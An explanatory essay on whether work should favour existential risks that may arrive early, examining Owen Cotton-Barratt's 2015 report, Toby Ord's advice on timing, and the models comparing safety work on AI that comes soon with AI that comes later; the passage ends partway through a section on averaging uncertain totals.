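# Should risks that may come early get priority? The general argument and the AI-specific one

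## What it means for a risk to come early

People who try to prevent catastrophes have to divide limited time and money among dangers without knowing when any of them will arrive. In August 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that risks that show up unexpectedly early deserve outsized attention "since we're the only people who can" give it. He was replying to Max_Daniel (2020), *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cotton-Barratt had worked out the argument five years earlier at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considered it a borderline major insight and suspected that others had thought of it before him.

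The timing of a risk affects how many people can work on it beforehand. Suppose a danger might arrive in ten years or in sixty. If it takes sixty, most of the people who will work on it have not started school yet, and they will probably have more money and better tools. If it takes ten, the workforce is roughly the people working now, plus whoever they can recruit and train in time. An hour of work today is therefore a much larger share of the total effort if the danger comes early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded from this, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, that people should put more effort into the early case than its likelihood and stakes alone would justify.

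### The ideas the argument relies on

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent tyranny or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers would also count. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *The Precipice*.

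Writers in this field compare precautions by expected value, because nobody can rerun the century to see which ones worked. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the standard definition of expected value as the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays either $50 or $150 has an expected value of $100. Expected value depends on more than likelihood, so a scenario with one chance in ten can deserve more effort than one with nine chances in ten, provided that effort does more than nine times as much good in the less likely scenario.

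"Good" here has to mean the good done by one more unit of work, given all the other work that people will do anyway. Economists call this marginal value, and it usually falls as more work is done. The first twenty volunteers who look for a lost hiker search the paths she probably took, and the next twenty search less likely places. Cotton-Barratt gives a more specific reason to expect diminishing returns in research, which is that nobody knows how hard the problems are. A problem might take ten researcher-years to solve, or ten thousand. If people have already spent ten researcher-years on it, ten more would double the total effort and have a decent chance of solving it, but if they have already spent ten thousand, ten more would make little difference.

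The value of an extra year of work depends on the total work, meaning all the useful work, past and future, that a problem will have received by the time people need a solution. Early arrival affects that value only by reducing the total. The argument could therefore fail where returns don't diminish. If every hour did the same good however many hours others put in, a small total would be no reason to add to it. Some projects even have rising returns over part of their range. A half-built bridge, for example, is no use to anyone. For projects like that, a bit more work may achieve nothing when the total is very small.

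### Three meanings of "early"

People use the word "early" of a risk in at least three ways, and a household has examples of all of them.

A risk can be early in the sense that we expect it sooner than other risks. A household whose car brakes will wear out within the year, and whose roof is good for another fifteen, expects trouble from the brakes first. A risk can also be early in the sense that it arrives before its own expected date, as would happen if a boiler of a kind that normally lasts a decade or more failed this winter. People sometimes also call a problem early, or near-term, because it is already doing damage, like a leaking pipe under the sink.

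The early-risk argument applies mainly to the boiler. In most scenarios, the household has years to save for a new one. If the boiler fails in January, only the money saved by then will help, so the first few hundred pounds are worth much more in that scenario than in the others. The leaking pipe also has a strong claim to attention, but for a different reason. Its damage is certain, and everyone who opens the cupboard can see it.

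The brakes example partly fits. Cotton-Barratt says we should prioritize risks we might have to face early over risks that cannot arrive until later, and a known near date limits the remaining work just as a surprise does. But when everybody knows the date, other people can plan around it, and we can find out roughly how much work the problem will get. When the date is uncertain, people are more likely to make the mistake of planning only for the most likely year.

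An early scenario is one in which people have to face a risk of uncertain date sooner than expected. Someone can work on such a scenario without predicting it, much as people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. She may think that a danger is probably fifty years off and still spend her career on the chance that it is ten. But that career will probably look silly afterwards. Cotton-Barratt imagines a danger that has a one per cent chance of coming soon. In most of the other ninety-nine cases, hindsight will suggest that the chance was always close to zero, and it is hard to ask a person for twenty years of work on those terms. He thought that the prospect of looking silly probably steers people away from early scenarios, but also that a liking for close, concrete problems draws people towards them. He cites no measurement of either tendency.

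Some risks, however, have no particular date. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* separates the dangers of being in a certain situation from the dangers of moving into a new one, a distinction it traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An asteroid strike is a danger of the first kind, a steady risk. Without any means of deflection, a strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Nuclear war is also a steady risk for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example of the second kind, a transition risk, which humanity runs only once, during the change.

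Asking "what if it comes early?" makes sense for a transition risk but is odder for a steady risk, because the catastrophe could happen in any year, including this one. There is a separate reason to act soon on steady risks. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war were one per cent a year and somebody knew how to halve it. Halving it now instead of ten years from now would reduce the total risk by about five percentage points. That would be true even if the same number of people were going to work on preventing nuclear war in every decade to come, so this reason doesn't depend on Cotton-Barratt's point about who has had time to help.

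The forum's article then infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are the larger share of the total and tend to be transition risks. The inference depends heavily on how strong that tendency is. Nuclear war is human-made but is a steady risk rather than a transition risk, so anyone who rates it highly has reason to be cautious about the inference.

### Two other reasons to put the near future first

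The early-risk argument is easy to mistake for what economists call pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Greaves illustrates this preference with a man called Ben, who discounts his own future enjoyment at sixty per cent a day. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. He chooses the one, because on Monday it is worth 0.4 of a doughnut to him and the two are worth only 0.32. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, as he could have foreseen on Monday.

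People have long disagreed about whether a society may discount in this way. Defenders argue, among other things, that people may favour their own generation somewhat as they favour their own families, and that strict impartiality would require the living to save an absurdly large share of their income (more than two thirds, on one calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow that Greaves reports) for descendants who will be richer anyway. The early-risk argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it works even with a discount rate of zero. At that rate, a catastrophe in 2090 counts exactly as much as one in 2035, and the only difference is how many other people will have had a chance to prevent it.

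The other similar argument is harder to distinguish from Cotton-Barratt's own, because he accepts both and presents them together. We may not be around to face the later risks, or some unforeseen event may ruin our long preparations. Either possibility lowers the expected value of work with a distant payoff, so this argument discounts such work because of possible catastrophe, not impatience.

This discount is usually small, though. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, reduced future benefits by 0.1 per cent a year, a figure the researcher Carl Shulman mentions in Max_Daniel's thread. At that rate, a benefit fifty years away keeps about 95 per cent of its value. Even with Ord's higher estimate of a one in six risk per century, a benefit at the end of the century keeps five sixths of its value. The early-risk argument can produce far bigger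 differences, because a problem that arises several decades from now may receive many times as much work as one that arises soon.

The two reasons support the same conclusion, and an argument can legitimately use both, but only once each. If someone's estimate of the probability of ever facing the later risk already allows for the chance that civilisation ends first, discounting that risk again for catastrophe counts that chance twice. Cotton-Barratt defines his probabilities to include that chance.

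### Ord's advice on timing, and the exception to it

Cotton-Barratt was qualifying earlier advice that leaned the other way. In July 2014, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour of work does the most good. For research aimed directly at a particular danger, his answer was mostly "later".

His reason is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. He imagines a woman who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that she had picked the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until the risk was clearer. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific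 research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The relevance factor is this ratio of the usefulness of work done today to that of work done just before people have to face the risk. The figure of a tenth is Ord's judgement, and he gives no derivation for it.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is course setting, since a movement that is training the wrong specialists saves more effort by finding out in year two than in year twenty. Skills and influence that last and need little upkeep are worth having sooner because there is longer to use them. Some work also increases the labour available later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an hour spent bringing in new people could, Ord thought, produce a hundred hours later, at least until the movement has found everyone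 it can easily reach. He adds that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or fall apart.

One consideration does favour starting direct research early, but it is the one Ord was least sure of. Some work has to be done in sequence, just as each storey of a skyscraper has to be built before the next, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years. But the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, which is short compared with a horizon of decades.

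He therefore recommended that the next decade go mainly to setting direction, building capacity and growing the field, with most direct work on specific risks coming later. He made exceptions for early research that might show whether a risk is credible, earn the subject academic respect, or give a young movement a shared focus. Even in these cases, the research is valuable because of how it affects later work.

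This is sensible advice if there is time to carry it out. Recruiting students who will do their best work in twenty years doesn't help if the danger arrives in eight. Ord took his dates for AI from a survey of 174 experts, whose median answer for even odds of roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among the most prominent researchers), and he concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. Those dates are now outdated, but the form of the reasoning still matters. Someone who gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040 also gives even odds that it comes sooner.

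Cotton-Barratt addressed this gap the following year. He argued that uncertainty about when a risk will come adds reasons to do more direct work soon, because only the present generation can do that work if the risk comes early. He said this could possibly outweigh the multiplying effect of growing the field, but did not claim that it always does. He also built two simple models to compare the value of extra work on AI that arrives soon with that of extra work on AI that arrives later.

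Two readers have a small version of this dispute in the comments on the copy of Ord's paper that the Global Priorities Project posted to the forum. One supposes that AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and that most safety research will happen after year twenty. Your share of the work is then larger if AI arrives in ten years, so, this reader argues, it is good to start soon. The other replies that people who start early take the easiest gains, which makes later work less effective, and that the two effects should cancel out.

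The answer is a good one for the fifty-year case. There, the people who come later would have picked the fruit themselves, and starting early mostly changes whose hands it ends up in. In the ten-year case nobody comes later. What the early worker leaves on the branch stays there, and the cancellation fails in just the scenario that the first reader had in mind. (His talk of shares is a little misleading, though. A larger share of the work is worth having only because returns diminish.)

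Ord's recommendation now includes something close to the exception. In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge against AI coming soon, when we are least prepared, by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability warrants. He suspects that people already working on AI risk do this enough, and perhaps too much. If someone's best option is a project that needs five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will remain the best option about half the time, even after accounting for the chance that AI arrives before then.

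## Finding out which version of the argument a report defends

A writer who says that early risks deserve priority may be making a claim about every kind of risk or only about AI. In the general version, any risk deserves extra weight if it might come early. In the AI-timing version, people who work on AI should give scenarios where advanced AI comes soon more weight than their probability alone would justify. The general version normally implies the AI-timing version, because AI is one of the risks it covers. The reverse doesn't follow, since a writer's reasons for favouring early AI scenarios may apply only to AI.

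Cotton-Barratt defends both versions in his 2015 report, and he marks the change from one to the other in a single short paragraph. Five questions help to tell the versions apart, in his report or anyone else's:

1. Does the writer compare two risks, or two possible dates for one risk?
2. Which sense of "early" does the writer have in mind?
3. Which premise does the conclusion depend on?
4. Would the argument still work if another risk took the place of AI?
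5. Does the writer want early risks to come first, or only to get more attention than they get now?

### What the answers change

Whether a foundation compares risks or dates can change where its money goes. If it compares engineered pandemics with AI, it may move a grant from one field to the other. If it compares AI in 2030 with AI in 2060, the grant stays within AI but may go to a different researcher. People can also compare dates for risks other than AI, as when a virologist asks whether to prepare for an engineered pandemic in five years or in thirty.

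Writers on AI use "near-term" loosely. Sometimes they mean harm that AI already does, such as unfair decisions about loans, and sometimes they mean the arrival of much more capable AI within a few years. The argument that few people will have had time to prepare is a reason to work on the second, but it has little to do with the first.

Imagining that one premise is no longer true helps show which premise an argument depends on. Suppose someone wants us to prepare for an engineered pandemic in the next five years, because few people will have worked on the problem by then and because we know roughly which viruses an attacker could use. Then governments announce a huge emergency programme, which ends the shortage of work but doesn't change what we know about the viruses. Whether this person should change their mind depends on which of the two reasons they were relying on.

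Replacing AI with another risk shows whether a writer is using an AI-only reason, one that depends on what AI can do. For example, people sometimes argue that we should work now on whatever we must settle before advanced AI arrives, because AI could help us with the rest afterwards. This is called deferral. The argument fails for an engineered virus, because a virus can't help us with the remaining problems. An argument that still works after the replacement may be much weaker for the new risk. If AI safety will have received ten times as much work by 2060 as by 2035, and the study of supervolcanoes only twice as much, an early date adds far more to the value of work on AI than to the value of work on supervolcanoes.

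The last question is how much priority the report says early scenarios should get. Suppose an institute spends 5 per cent of its budget on early scenarios and a good argument supports spending 20 per cent. Early scenarios should then get four times as much as they do now, but later ones should still get most of the money. A claim that something needs more attention than it gets now also goes out of date when people act on it. In his 2026 advice, Ord wants extra weight for short AI timelines but suspects that people working on AI risk already give them enough.

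### The 2015 report, part by part

Cotton-Barratt states the general version in his abstract. His main claim, qualified with "all else being equal", is that we should work sooner rather than later and should favour risks that might arrive early. He supports this with our uncertainty about when we'll face different risks, diminishing returns, and the expectation that more people will work on these risks in future. He discusses AI, as a major application, only in the third and last paragraph, where he makes the weaker claim that we "may be" underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon.

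Someone who read only the abstract would probably report that Cotton-Barratt showed that early risks deserve priority over later ones. They might also expect him to compare, say, a pandemic in the 2020s with an AI catastrophe in the 2060s, which he never does. And they might leave out "all else being equal", which matters because real risks differ in how likely they are and how much anyone can do about them.

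The overview that follows is also general, but he has already changed the comparison. He describes a single problem, of any kind, that people may need to solve either early or late. He gives the early case extra weight, but the late case can still take priority if it is likely enough.

Cotton-Barratt then takes up Ord's question of when to do direct research and when to build up the field. A reader who stopped there could fairly, but incompletely, describe the report as a reply to Ord about timing. Cotton-Barratt adds that later risks may get more attention as well as more time, so early risks could have too few people working on them for both reasons.

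In section 1.2, the argument narrows from risks in general to AI. He first says that the same consideration should make us prioritize risks we might have to face early over risks we won't have to face until later. In the next paragraph he restricts the rest of the article to comparing safety work for AI that comes soon with safety work for AI that comes later. He does this "for the sake of concreteness" and because the question is important. He says that many of the considerations carry over to other existential risks or groups of them, but he doesn't specify which considerations.

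This is a reasonable way to write a short report, but he moves from risks in general to AI and, at the same time, from comparing risks to comparing dates. A worked comparison of two different risks would have tested the abstract's claim more directly.

In section 2, he assumes that AI safety is valuable and asks how to divide resources within the field. "Soon" means within two decades of 2015, and "later" means the five or so decades after that. He leaves out the possibility that AI takes longer still, since current work would probably matter less in that case. He admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but he put it where he thought the best strategies might diverge.

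If AI comes soon, he favours direct research on problems such as value loading, which means getting a machine to adopt the values we want. Researchers might also have to guess what kind of AI they will face, so that they have at least some cases solved. If AI comes later, encouraging people to pursue careers in the field may do more good, though it could take decades to produce results. He suggests a portfolio of separate efforts for the two cases, so even here he isn't asking everyone to put the early case first.

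Two considerations favour the early case. We have a better idea of what will be useful in it, and an extra year of work adds to a smaller total. By the estimates he collected, the second matters much more. On the other side, almost everyone in 2015 thought AI was much more likely to come later, and a late date leaves time for recruitment to pay off. None of this depends on what AI can do, so the same reasoning would make sense for engineered pandemics, although the estimates would have to change.

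So someone who read only sections 2 and 3 would correctly see that the subject is AI, but could easily and mistakenly think that the reasons are specific to AI too. She might also report that Cotton-Barratt ranks AI above other dangers, though he assumes that AI safety matters and doesn't compare it with anything else.

His conclusions in section 3 are cautious. He builds two simple models that lean in opposite directions, and infers that work on neither case is several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other. An unusually good opportunity in one is therefore often worth more than a typical opportunity in the other. He says the models "weakly suggest" that we should increase our focus on AI that comes soon. That suggestion depends on how people were dividing their effort in 2015, so we can't apply it to another year without checking how they divide it then.

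He also saw a danger in acting on it. If work on early AI grew too large and seemed to express confidence that AI was coming soon, the field might look silly when AI failed to arrive. That could make it harder to get attention for the case where AI comes later, which he thought more likely. He believed people could guard against this.

The appendix goes back to the comparison of risks. Cotton-Barratt replaces AI-soon and AI-later with A and B, which can be any two existential risks, and adds terms for differences that he had left out of the simpler models. But he gives no estimates for any pair of risks, and he doesn't require A to come before B. Somebody who started with the appendix would find a method for comparing risks and might miss the claim that early ones deserve more weight. (He twice describes the result as a comparison of "soon work to later work", a phrase that seems to be left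 over from the AI case.)

A fair summary is that Cotton-Barratt gives a general argument for extra weight on early risks but works it out only for the question of when AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt tentatively recommends more work on the possibility that AI comes early than people were doing at the time.

### How old is the idea?

The difference between the versions came up again when people tried to date the argument. In the forum thread that Max_Daniel started in August 2020, Cotton-Barratt said the earliest occurrence he knew of was from 2015. Michael Aird replied that he hadn't seen the idea before the 2015 paper either. He had recently looked into related questions for a post on the best timing of work and donations, so he thought there was a good chance he would have seen the idea if people had discussed it widely.

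Another commenter, raising what they called a nitpick, said that the person they were answering, apparently Cotton-Barratt, might have meant the general point and not the specific claim about AI. But they linked to a report he had already published in 2014, and they vaguely remembered a lot of discussion of such arguments that year. It isn't certain who wrote the comment or which report it linked to.

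One candidate is *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a short paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord from August 2014. The authorship, year and subject all fit. Ord's paper on the timing of labour came out a month earlier, but Ord wrote it alone.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "takeoff speed" to mean roughly how long it takes to get from the first AI of near-human ability to AI that far exceeds us in almost everything. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one years or decades. They think a slow takeoff is more likely to go well. Researchers could see what kind of system they had, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern could also grow to match concern about climate change, bringing in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up, so a single system would be less likely to dominate,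 though Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure this is good overall.

They recommend pushing for a slow takeoff wherever we can influence the speed. But they recommend that safety researchers generally aim their work at a fast takeoff, because it would leave much less time for safety work and an extra hour of that work would probably make a much larger difference.

This is the premise about total work that Cotton-Barratt used the following year, but he and Ord apply it to the speed of a takeoff, not its date. A takeoff could begin in 2080 and be over in a week. People would have had decades to prepare, but there would be no rush of new workers once the danger was obvious. Similarly, a household boiler of any age could rattle for months before it fails, like a slow takeoff, or fail without warning, like a fast one.

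If this was the report behind the link, the commenter was right that the central reasoning was already in print for AI in 2014. Cotton-Barratt's date could still be right for the general version and for the claim about AI that comes soon, since he and the commenter would have been dating different claims. Cotton-Barratt had allowed for something like this himself.

Confusing speed with date could also lead a reader to think that Cotton-Barratt changed his mind between 2014 and 2015, though his two statements are compatible. In 2014, he and Ord thought that people in AI safety had already accepted the point and were sensibly concentrating on fast takeoffs. In 2015, he thought that scenarios in which AI arrives soon might be getting too little work.

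In the 2014 paper, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also say that it may be reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when doing technical research, but that it's a mistake to assume one when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, so anyone who takes a fast takeoff for granted should oppose it. But a system that is hard to understand may also have trouble improving itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so they suggest that we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI. The same problem applies to dates, since somebody who plans only for early AI may overlook ways to delay it.

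In a comment on the forum copy of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, a reader asked whether the value of extra work depends on how hopeful we are about each kind of takeoff. The reader suggested that work might matter most when our chances of success are neither very low nor very high. If so, a scenario that has received very little work could be a poor place to add more.

The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody had robust arguments about how hard the problem was. Such a curve is also plausible, according to the reply, if each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the amount of work. Steps near the left then take much less work, and an extra hour may do more good there than in the middle. So the argument for aiming at fast takeoffs depends on our not knowing how hard the problem is, as well as on the small total amount of work. If we knew that the problem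 needed ten thousand researcher-years, adding a few hours in a scenario that will get only fifty researcher-years would achieve almost nothing.

### A different reason in a later interview

Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from around the time of the institute's 2018 grants competition. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The interview is entirely about AI, and in it he defends the AI-timing version of the argument. He says that we have "more leverage over the near-term scenarios" because we can better judge what they will look like. Leverage here means the expected impact of given resources if a particular timeline turns out to be correct, regardless of how probable that timeline is.

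The context shows that by "near-term scenarios" he means advanced AI arriving soon. A hurried reader could take the phrase to mean the harms that AI was already doing, because the article begins with privacy and biased algorithms and only later turns to catastrophic risks. Just before the quotation, the interviewer contrasts AI that arrives in five years, in which case researchers might have to stick to essentials such as making systems more transparent, with AI that arrives in thirty, in which case they would have time for more theory. The interviewer also describes researchers who spend years making neural networks safe, only to find that advanced AI works on quite different principles.

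The premise here is the relevance factor, or how well today's work will hold up. Cotton-Barratt had used it in 2015 alongside the point about total work, but in the Future of Life Institute interview he gives only this reason for favouring near-term scenarios. If thousands of people began preparing for early AI tomorrow, the argument from total work would become much weaker, but we would still know more about what AI will be like in five years than in thirty. If researchers instead learned to foresee the design of AI decades ahead, the argument from relevance would lose its force and the argument from total work would survive.

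The interview is only about AI, but this reason applies to other risks too. Public-health planners, for example, know more about the outbreaks they may face next year than about those of 2070. Ord had used the same fact to argue for leaving most direct research until later. The two arguments are compatible, because Ord was asking when to do the research, and Cotton-Barratt was asking which scenarios today's research should aim at.

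Greater leverage also doesn't show that early AI should get priority. If an hour of work would do twice as much good on an early timeline as on a late one, but the early timeline is only a quarter as likely, the hour is still better spent on the late one.

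## Comparing work on early and late scenarios: the 2015 model

An early scenario is usually less likely than a late one, but an hour of work usually does more good in it. To find out which difference is bigger, Cotton-Barratt splits the value of one more unit of work on a problem X into two probabilities:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that people will have to face the problem, and m(X) is the probability that the extra unit of work turns failure into success. The formula has no term for how good success would be, so preventing a catastrophe in 2030 counts the same as preventing one in 2070.

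Cotton-Barratt could ask his colleagues for p. To get m, he used a theory about problems whose difficulty nobody knows.

### What one more year of work is worth

Suppose that a problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, and that doing any less achieves nothing. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier Global Priorities Project essay that the 2015 report builds on, makes this simplification. Suppose also that researchers will have put in 1,000 years of work by the time people need a solution. If the problem takes 400 years of work, they will solve it anyway, and if it takes 50,000, one more year won't be enough. An extra year matters only if the problem takes more than 1,000 years of work and no more than 1,001.

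The value of the extra year therefore depends on how likely the difficulty is to fall in that small gap. We could estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but we don't know even to the nearest factor of ten how much work it would take to achieve fusion power or describe human values precisely. A problem meets the essay's rough test for this kind of ignorance if there is no tenfold range of difficulty to which we would give more than a 30 per cent chance.

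Someone that ignorant might reasonably give each tenfold range the same probability. If the problem takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, there are four such ranges, each with a 25 per cent chance. The range from 1,000 to 10,000 covers 9,000 researcher-years and the next covers 90,000, so a single year in the higher range is, on average, a tenth as likely to be the one that solves the problem.

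The same thing in symbols, with x and y for the lowest and highest plausible difficulty and r for the total work, is:

chance of success = ln(r/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

The chance rises with the logarithm of r, and the slope of the curve gives the value of one more unit:

1 ÷ (r × ln(y/x))

In the example, ln(y/x) is about 9.2. An extra year of work adds about 0.011 percentage points to the chance of success if the total is 1,000 years, and about 0.0011 if the total is 10,000. Doubling the work adds 7.5 percentage points in either case.

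The difficulty constant c, equal to 1/ln(y/x), is the part of this that doesn't depend on r. It changes little from one problem to the next, because it depends on how many tenfold ranges our uncertainty covers and not on where they lie. If we are unsure across six tenfold ranges for one problem and three for another, the first has half the c of the second. Cotton-Barratt left c out of his simple version for this reason. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that anyone who says one cause is a hundred times more tractable than another must believe that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second.

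This assumes that the total lies between x and y. An extra year achieves nothing if it leaves the total below the lowest plausible difficulty. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work. Vaccinating the world against a new virus is similar, since the first million dollars cannot deliver billions of doses, however quickly the science goes. At the upper end, there may be a slow, tedious method that is sure to work for 100,000 units, in which case much of the probability is concentrated near that figure.

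There is also some historical evidence for logarithmic returns. In a companion essay about whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, as we would expect if every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though there may be other reasons for that. This evidence is about fields with many separate problems, so it only indirectly supports a claim about one problem with a deadline.

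### The first model

Work done years ahead may turn out to be partly useless, so Cotton-Barratt multiplies by the relevance factor, n. He also measures total work in relevance-weighted units, so that a year of research that ends up half useful counts as half a year. This gives m(X) = c(X) × n(X) ÷ r(X). For any two problems A and B, the ratio of the values of extra work is then:

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

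The last fraction is inverted because an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. If the result is above 1, the next unit should go to A.

People in effective altruism often compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, which roughly correspond to p, c and 1/r here. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains, that framework holds by definition, whatever the returns look like. It implies logarithmic returns only if we also assume that tractability and importance stay the same as resources grow, which Cotton-Barratt suggested in a talk.

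For AI that comes soon (by 2035) and AI that comes later (between then and 2085), Cotton-Barratt collected these estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Input | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(soon)/p(later) | how likely each scenario is | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(soon)/n(later) | how relevant today's work will be | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
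| r(later)/r(soon) | total work by the time AI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(later)/h(soon) | work already done by 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The first model uses the first three rows. At the median values, work on AI that comes soon is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as work on AI that comes later. The early scenario is about 4.5 times less likely, but an hour of work does 15 times as much good in it. That 15 is the product of a factor of 10 for the smaller total and only 1.5 for better foresight.

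The ratio of 3.3 applies to the next unit of work, and it falls as people add work to early scenarios. It doesn't mean that early scenarios should get 3.3 times the money, or all of it. Suppose that early scenarios were going to receive 1,000 researcher-years and late ones 10,000. If people add work to the early side, the advantage disappears once the early total reaches about 3,300, because 0.22 × 1.5 × 10,000/3,300 is 1. In this model, then, the median estimates support roughly tripling the work on early scenarios, which would still leave late ones with about three times as much.

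The model used very few estimates. Eight people estimated the likelihood after discussing it, so their answers may not be fully independent. Each of the other inputs had five estimates, made without discussion. Multiplying the lowest answers together gives a ratio of about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Nobody necessarily held either combination of views, and the range is more useful as a warning about how uncertain the result is than as a forecast.

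Total work is the only input whose lowest estimate reverses the result when the other two stay at their medians. It brings the ratio down to 0.46, while the lowest relevance estimate leaves it at 1.1 and the lowest likelihood leaves it at about 2.5. With the median likelihood, early work comes out ahead in 19 of the 25 possible pairings of one person's answer on relevance with one person's answer on total work. So the result doesn't depend on using the medians for those two inputs, but a reader who expects AI safety to receive only two or three times as much work by the later date should not accept it.

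### When work attracts more work

In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt calls this assumption particularly questionable, and his second model takes the opposite extreme, with the total work on each problem growing exponentially because of the attention and work it has already received. If we raise the total so far by 1 per cent, it stays 1 per cent higher than it would have been, up to the deadline.

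Say that people have done 100 years of work on a problem and we add one more. If the total was going to reach 1,000 by the deadline, it now reaches 1,010. If it was going to reach 10,000, it reaches 10,100. With logarithmic returns, the chance of success goes up by the same amount in both cases, because each total is 1 per cent larger. The date no longer matters. What matters is how much work people have done already, which Cotton-Barratt calls h, because one extra year is a bigger percentage of a small total. The ratio becomes:

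v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one. This result is no more robust than the other. The lowest and highest estimates give 0.17 and 17, and early work would be worth more if people had already done more than about four and a half times as much work on the late scenario as on the early one, which two of the five researchers thought was the case.

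(The full version in Cotton-Barratt's appendix also includes the ratio of the two fields' growth rates. He leaves it out of the simple version because it's unclear which field would grow faster and the ratio is unlikely to be large. In the derivation above the growth rate cancels anyway, since a 1 per cent boost stays a 1 per cent boost at any speed of growth.)

Some projects grow like this. In an essay published by Forethought in 2026, Ord recalls founding Giving What We Can with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and he reckons their combined impact is thousands of times what he would have had alone. Such a project achieves little if the deadline is three years away.

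But fields don't grow exponentially for ever. Once a field has recruited most of the people who might join, a head start in 2015 no longer makes it 1 per cent larger. Cotton-Barratt says that his growth assumptions are probably unrealistic and that they favour late scenarios. He also assumes that early-focused and late-focused work don't stimulate each other. He thinks this is unrealistic too, but he isn't sure which kind of work the assumption favours.

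He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The geometric mean of 3.3 and 0.66 is about 1.5, which slightly favours early scenarios, but he doesn't say in the report that the models deserve equal weight. The two calculations fit his cautious conclusions. They also led him to conclude that work on late scenarios is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work. A technical paper does little to help with AI in 2070 if nobody builds on it, so people should design work on late scenarios to attract that interest.

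### How quickly returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithm does "quite a bit of work" in the models. We can test how much by letting the value of an extra unit fall as r to the power −a. If a is 1, we have logarithmic returns again. If a is 0, returns don't diminish. With the median estimates, the first result becomes:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10^a

At a = 1 this is 3.3, and at a = 0, where only the likelihood and relevance terms remain, it is 0.33. It drops below 1 when a is less than about 0.48. So the first model favours early scenarios as long as returns diminish at more than about half the rate the logarithm implies.

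Half the rate is a realistic possibility. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. AI safety was a young field in 2015. If success in it also grows with the square root of the work, a is 0.5 and the first result is 1.04, which is roughly a tie. But a count of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, as Cotton-Barratt points out, and it is weak evidence of whether one particular problem will be solved in time.

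The threshold depends on the estimate of total work. If late scenarios will get 30 times as much work as early ones, early work remains better until a falls to about 0.33, but if they will get only five times as much, it remains better only until a falls to about 0.69. Someone who is unsure about logarithmic returns therefore needs a bigger gap in total work before she can rely on the argument.

No value of *a* describes a problem that needs a known minimum amount of work. For such a problem, a few more years of work may be worth nothing, while enough to reach the minimum could be worth a lot. So a large funder and a single researcher with the same beliefs could reach different answers.

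### Averaging over uncertain totals

Nobody knows how much work, r, a problem will have received by 2060. The value of an extra year is proportional to 1/r, so we have to calculate 1/r for each possible total and average the results. Putting the average forecast into the formula as r would give the wrong answer.

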